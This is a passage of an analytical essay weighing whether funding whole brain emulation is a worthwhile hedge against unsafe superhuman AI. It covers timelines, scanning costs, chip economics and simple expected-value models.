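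Eth hoped that emulation could be made to arrive before neuromorphic AI by developing nanoscale neural probes, devices not yet built that could monitor large numbers of synapses in a living brain. He thought emulation probably couldn't succeed without them, whereas neuromorphic AI might, so developing them should help emulation more. For example, if the probes moved neuromorphic AI from 2060 to 2055 and emulation from 2063 to 2053, emulation would come first. But if de novo AI arrives in 2045, it comes first with or without the probes. Eth's proposal therefore depends on de novo AI being slow, which looks less likely now than it did in 2017.

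### What neuroscience has given AI

Neuroscience gave AI some of its early ideas but contributed very little to most recent progress. Artificial neurons began in 1943 as a simplified model of real ones. Convolutional networks, the type to which AlexNet belonged, took their layered design from studies of the visual cortex in cats, but they apply the same weights at every position in an image, which isn't biologically plausible. In temporal-difference learning, a program learns from errors in its predictions of reward. Rich Sutton published the method in 1988, nearly a decade before a well-known study found that dopamine neurons signal errors of this kind, though it is commonly given as an example of neuroscience's influence on AI.

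The Human Brain Project is a rough test of the workshop's worry. It supported two brain-inspired computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, but the leading AI developers don't train their models on either. There is no sign that the project brought superintelligence noticeably closer.

People who oppose emulation research explain this record by arguing that neuroscientists haven't yet discovered how brains learn, so AI developers have had little to borrow. If so, the past is a poor guide to what would happen after such a discovery. Some investors are apparently betting on one. A company called Flourish has reportedly raised \$500 million, more than ten times what the whole field of emulation seems to receive in a year, and one of its neuroscientists wants to find the brain's "core algorithm".

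### Emulation after advanced AI

Human brain emulation, in turn, already needs some form of AI, because correcting neuron tracings by hand would take too long. In the largest sample of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's tracing. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million working years. The computing would cost far less than this labor. At 1,000 operations per voxel, tracing all $10^{21}$ voxels would take $10^{24}$ FLOP, which one H100 could do in about 32 years for some \$560,000 at \$2 an hour.

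AI can also fit models to recordings and choose the most informative experiments, but it can't make tissue absorb chemicals much faster. A memo posted online in 2026 estimates how long a human emulation would take if superhuman AI arrived tomorrow and people spent around \$10 billion on the scan.

| Step | Time | What AI could speed up | Physical steps that set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the update rules | 3–12 months | Choosing experiments, replacing some with simulations | Each batch of neurons grown in a dish takes 1–3 months to mature |
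| Test the method on a mouse | 2–4 months | Tracing, building the model | Each attempt requires a new brain and weeks of preparation and scanning |
| Scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2–4 months | Tracing, running the robots | Fixing, swelling and staining the tissue take several weeks |

The steps mostly have to happen in order, and together they take between 7 and 20 months. The memo's author thinks six months might be possible if almost everything worked the first time, but thinks more than a year is more realistic.

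The first step is the least certain, because nobody has worked out the full update rules for even one type of neuron. To find them, researchers stimulate a neuron in a dish, wait, then preserve it and examine its molecules. Each measurement costs \$30 to \$100. A million would cost around \$100 million, but if the rules depend heavily on context, researchers might need a hundred million measurements, which would cost \$5 billion to \$10 billion. Simulating the molecules in a small part of a synapse currently costs at least \$20,000 per measurement. The best hope of shortening this step is that AI might find much cheaper ways to simulate them, though researchers would still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

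More equipment can shorten the imaging. Scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 fast light-sheet microscopes, so scanning it in four months would take 48,000, and in two months 96,000. Manufacturers worldwide make a few hundred similar research microscopes each year. The estimate assumes that factories could build the additional microscopes while researchers were still working on update rules and mice.

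These calculations are rough. Claude, an AI model, helped the author write the memo and drafted most of its appendices. One appendix lists 6.5 hours as the time to image a cubic millimetre of tissue, but LICONN's developers needed that long for a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Even at the faster speed assumed for the memo's human scan, a cubic millimetre would take nearly five days. The mistake hardly affects the total, because the number of microscopes was calculated separately.

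The allowance for testing is more likely to be badly wrong. Update rules act over days and weeks, so checking whether an emulated mouse learns properly requires watching living mice for at least that long. If the test fails, researchers have to change the method and try again. They also can't compare a human emulation with the original's later behaviour, because the scan destroys the brain. A year therefore seems closer to a minimum than a central estimate, unless superhuman AI finds a much better way to scan. According to the memo, that is unlikely, because any method has to extract petabytes of detail from the tissue.

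If emulation takes $d$ years after superhuman AI, and somebody still wants to pay for it, then

$$T_{\text{emulation}} \le T_{\text{AI}} + d.$$

In the earlier example, emulation alone would have arrived in 2070 and the algorithmic route in 2045. With $d = 2$, emulation arrives by 2047, but superintelligence still arrives in 2045. A forecast of emulation in the 2040s may therefore be mostly a forecast about AI, and combining it with an AI forecast as if the two were independent would count the same progress twice.

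### Money, people and chips

Emulation is much too small a field to take resources from AI. One of its more committed funders is the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies. The institute's announcement for *Foresight’s 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025) lists \$5 million a year in grants for neurotechnology that might make AI safer and a \$1 million prize for "lo-fi" emulations, which aim to copy a brain in less biological detail. AI companies, by contrast, can presumably outbid brain laboratories for programmers.

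Chips will matter more once there is an emulation to run. At \$2 an hour for each H100, an emulation on 20,000 chips would cost \$40,000 an hour. If it ran at one to five times human speed, each human-equivalent hour of work would cost \$8,000 to \$40,000, compared with perhaps \$200 for a senior professional. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current AI model. Even if each copy did only a small part of a person's work, the emulation would probably have few customers. Hanson's economy of copied workers would therefore need much cheaper emulations or a stalled AI industry.

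But AI companies also pay for better chips, which emulation researchers can use. The AI boom probably makes brain emulation technically easier even as it removes most of the commercial reason to pursue it.

### Emulation as a hedge

The main argument for funding emulation anyway is that nobody knows how to give a designed AI human values. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes emulation as potentially "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". Eth adds that psychologists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people, and that brains tolerate small errors. An emulation that went wrong would start with roughly human abilities in a world of billions of humans. Its tangled design would also make it slow to improve, which should give people time to stop it.

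Emulations could then help to build safer AI. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon argued that if a country was four years ahead of its rivals and ran emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety. The estimates for present chips allow about five times human speed, which would give them 20 years and so help much less.

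Bostrom raised an objection in his 2014 book. De novo AI will eventually be more powerful than emulations, so humanity has to survive its arrival whichever comes first. Developing emulation beforehand adds another dangerous transition. Eth replied that emulations might make the second transition much safer. If $s_1$ is the chance that the arrival of emulation goes well, $s_2$ the chance that emulations then handle de novo AI well, and $s$ the chance of success without them, emulation first is better when

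$$s_1 s_2 > s.$$

With the workshop's figures of 14 per cent for $s$ and 70 per cent for $s_1$, the extra transition is justified only if emulations would succeed with de novo AI more than 20 per cent of the time. People who are pessimistic about AI should find this a fairly low threshold. But someone who puts $s$ at 80 per cent and $s_1$ at 70 per cent can't justify the extra transition, however capable the emulations are.

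The values of emulations are less certain than the argument suggests. Eth expects the public to favour copying ethical people, but he concedes that employers in the economy Hanson describes would choose the most profitable workers. He also concedes that fierce competition might lead firms to neglect safety. A copy with slightly wrong update rules might think like someone on a strong drug. And the more researchers fill gaps in the model with ordinary machine learning, the less reason there is to expect it to have human values.

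### Does emulation research mostly speed up AI?

Opponents argue that a project is much more likely to get part of the way to an emulation than to finish one. If it stops halfway, it leaves behind tools and knowledge that AI developers can use, but no trustworthy copy of a person. Salamon acknowledged that advances in computing power, brain imaging and computational neuroscience also speed up brain-like AI. A project with hundreds of staff would struggle to keep its results secret over many years.

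Suppose funding raises the chance that emulation comes first by $x$ and the chance that neuromorphic AI comes first by $y$, both at the expense of de novo AI. If the chances of a good outcome are $w_E$, $w_N$ and $w_D$ respectively, the funding helps when

$$x(w_E - w_D) > y(w_D - w_N).$$

If the chance of a good outcome is 28 per cent for emulation, 7 per cent for neuromorphic AI and the workshop's 14 per cent for de novo AI, funding emulation is worthwhile only if $y$ is less than twice $x$. The first two figures are only illustrations, but they show that emulation could be by far the safest kind of AI and still be a bad thing to fund.

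Supporters can reply that the effect on AI is tiny. The 2026 memo attributes about 3 per cent of future AI progress to neuroscience and puts annual spending on the relevant research at \$1–2 billion. An extra \$100 million is 5 to 10 per cent of a year's spending, so it would bring advanced AI forward by

$$0.03 \times (0.05\ \text{to}\ 0.1) \times 365 \approx 0.5\ \text{to}\ 1.1\ \text{days}.$$

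If we allow for a possible breakthrough, the share rises from 3 to 10 per cent and the result rises to between two and four days. This is reassuring about small grants, but less reassuring about a project large enough to succeed. If the effect grew in proportion to funding, \$10 billion would make AI arrive two to four months sooner, or six months to a year sooner if we allow for a breakthrough.

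Another reply is to fund only brain maps, which don't directly reveal how brains learn. That seems safer, but it postpones the problem, because an emulation that can't learn is of little use for AI safety. The update rules that let a brain learn are what emulation researchers most need, and probably also what AI developers most want.

### Would it arrive in time?

The memo's case against funding is that emulation will come too late to affect the first superhuman AI. Even Schons's optimistic date for emulating a human is the late 2040s, and he doubts that AI will speed up every part of a long chain of laboratory work. If advanced AI comes first, emulations might take another year or more, and they would then be more expensive and less capable than the AI they were supposed to make safe. The author concludes that emulations could help only if governments banned AI development until the emulations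 were ready.

Suppose the ban has a constant chance $h$ of collapsing each month and the first emulation takes $T$ months. The chance that finishing $\Delta$ months sooner beats the collapse is about

$$h \Delta e^{-hT},$$

which is highest when $h = 1/T$. The memo's author estimates that \$100 million spent now would save only 0.3 months, because advanced AI would quickly redo most of the work. With $T = 12$, this gives at most 0.9 per cent, and the author uses 0.3 per cent as more typical. Multiplying by a 1 per cent chance that such a ban exists and emulations are useful, and by a 10-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe if they arrive in time, gives a benefit of three in a million.

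Most of these inputs are guesses, but the argument doesn't depend on their accuracy. Its main weakness is that it covers only futures in which AI arrives first, while a hedge is meant to help when the expected outcome doesn't happen. If AI stalls for decades, emulation could still come first, and a billion dollars might bring it forward by years because the field now receives so little funding. But a stalled AI industry would also have the most to gain from discoveries about how brains learn, so the hedge is most likely to produce neuromorphic AI in the same future in which it is most valuable.

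Shorter AI forecasts have made this dilemma worse. According to Foresight Institute, they helped renew interest in emulation as a safety measure, but they also imply less time to build one. On present evidence, timing is the strongest reason not to fund a human emulation as protection against the first superhuman AI.

This is a much weaker reason not to fund work on flies and fish. Asimov Press makes a scientific case for emulations that does not depend on beating AI. Researchers could manipulate emulations like any other computer model, but they would behave more like real brains. Studying small animals is also the cheapest way to find out whether anyone can measure update rules well enough to build an emulation that learns, and therefore how realistic the hedge ever was.
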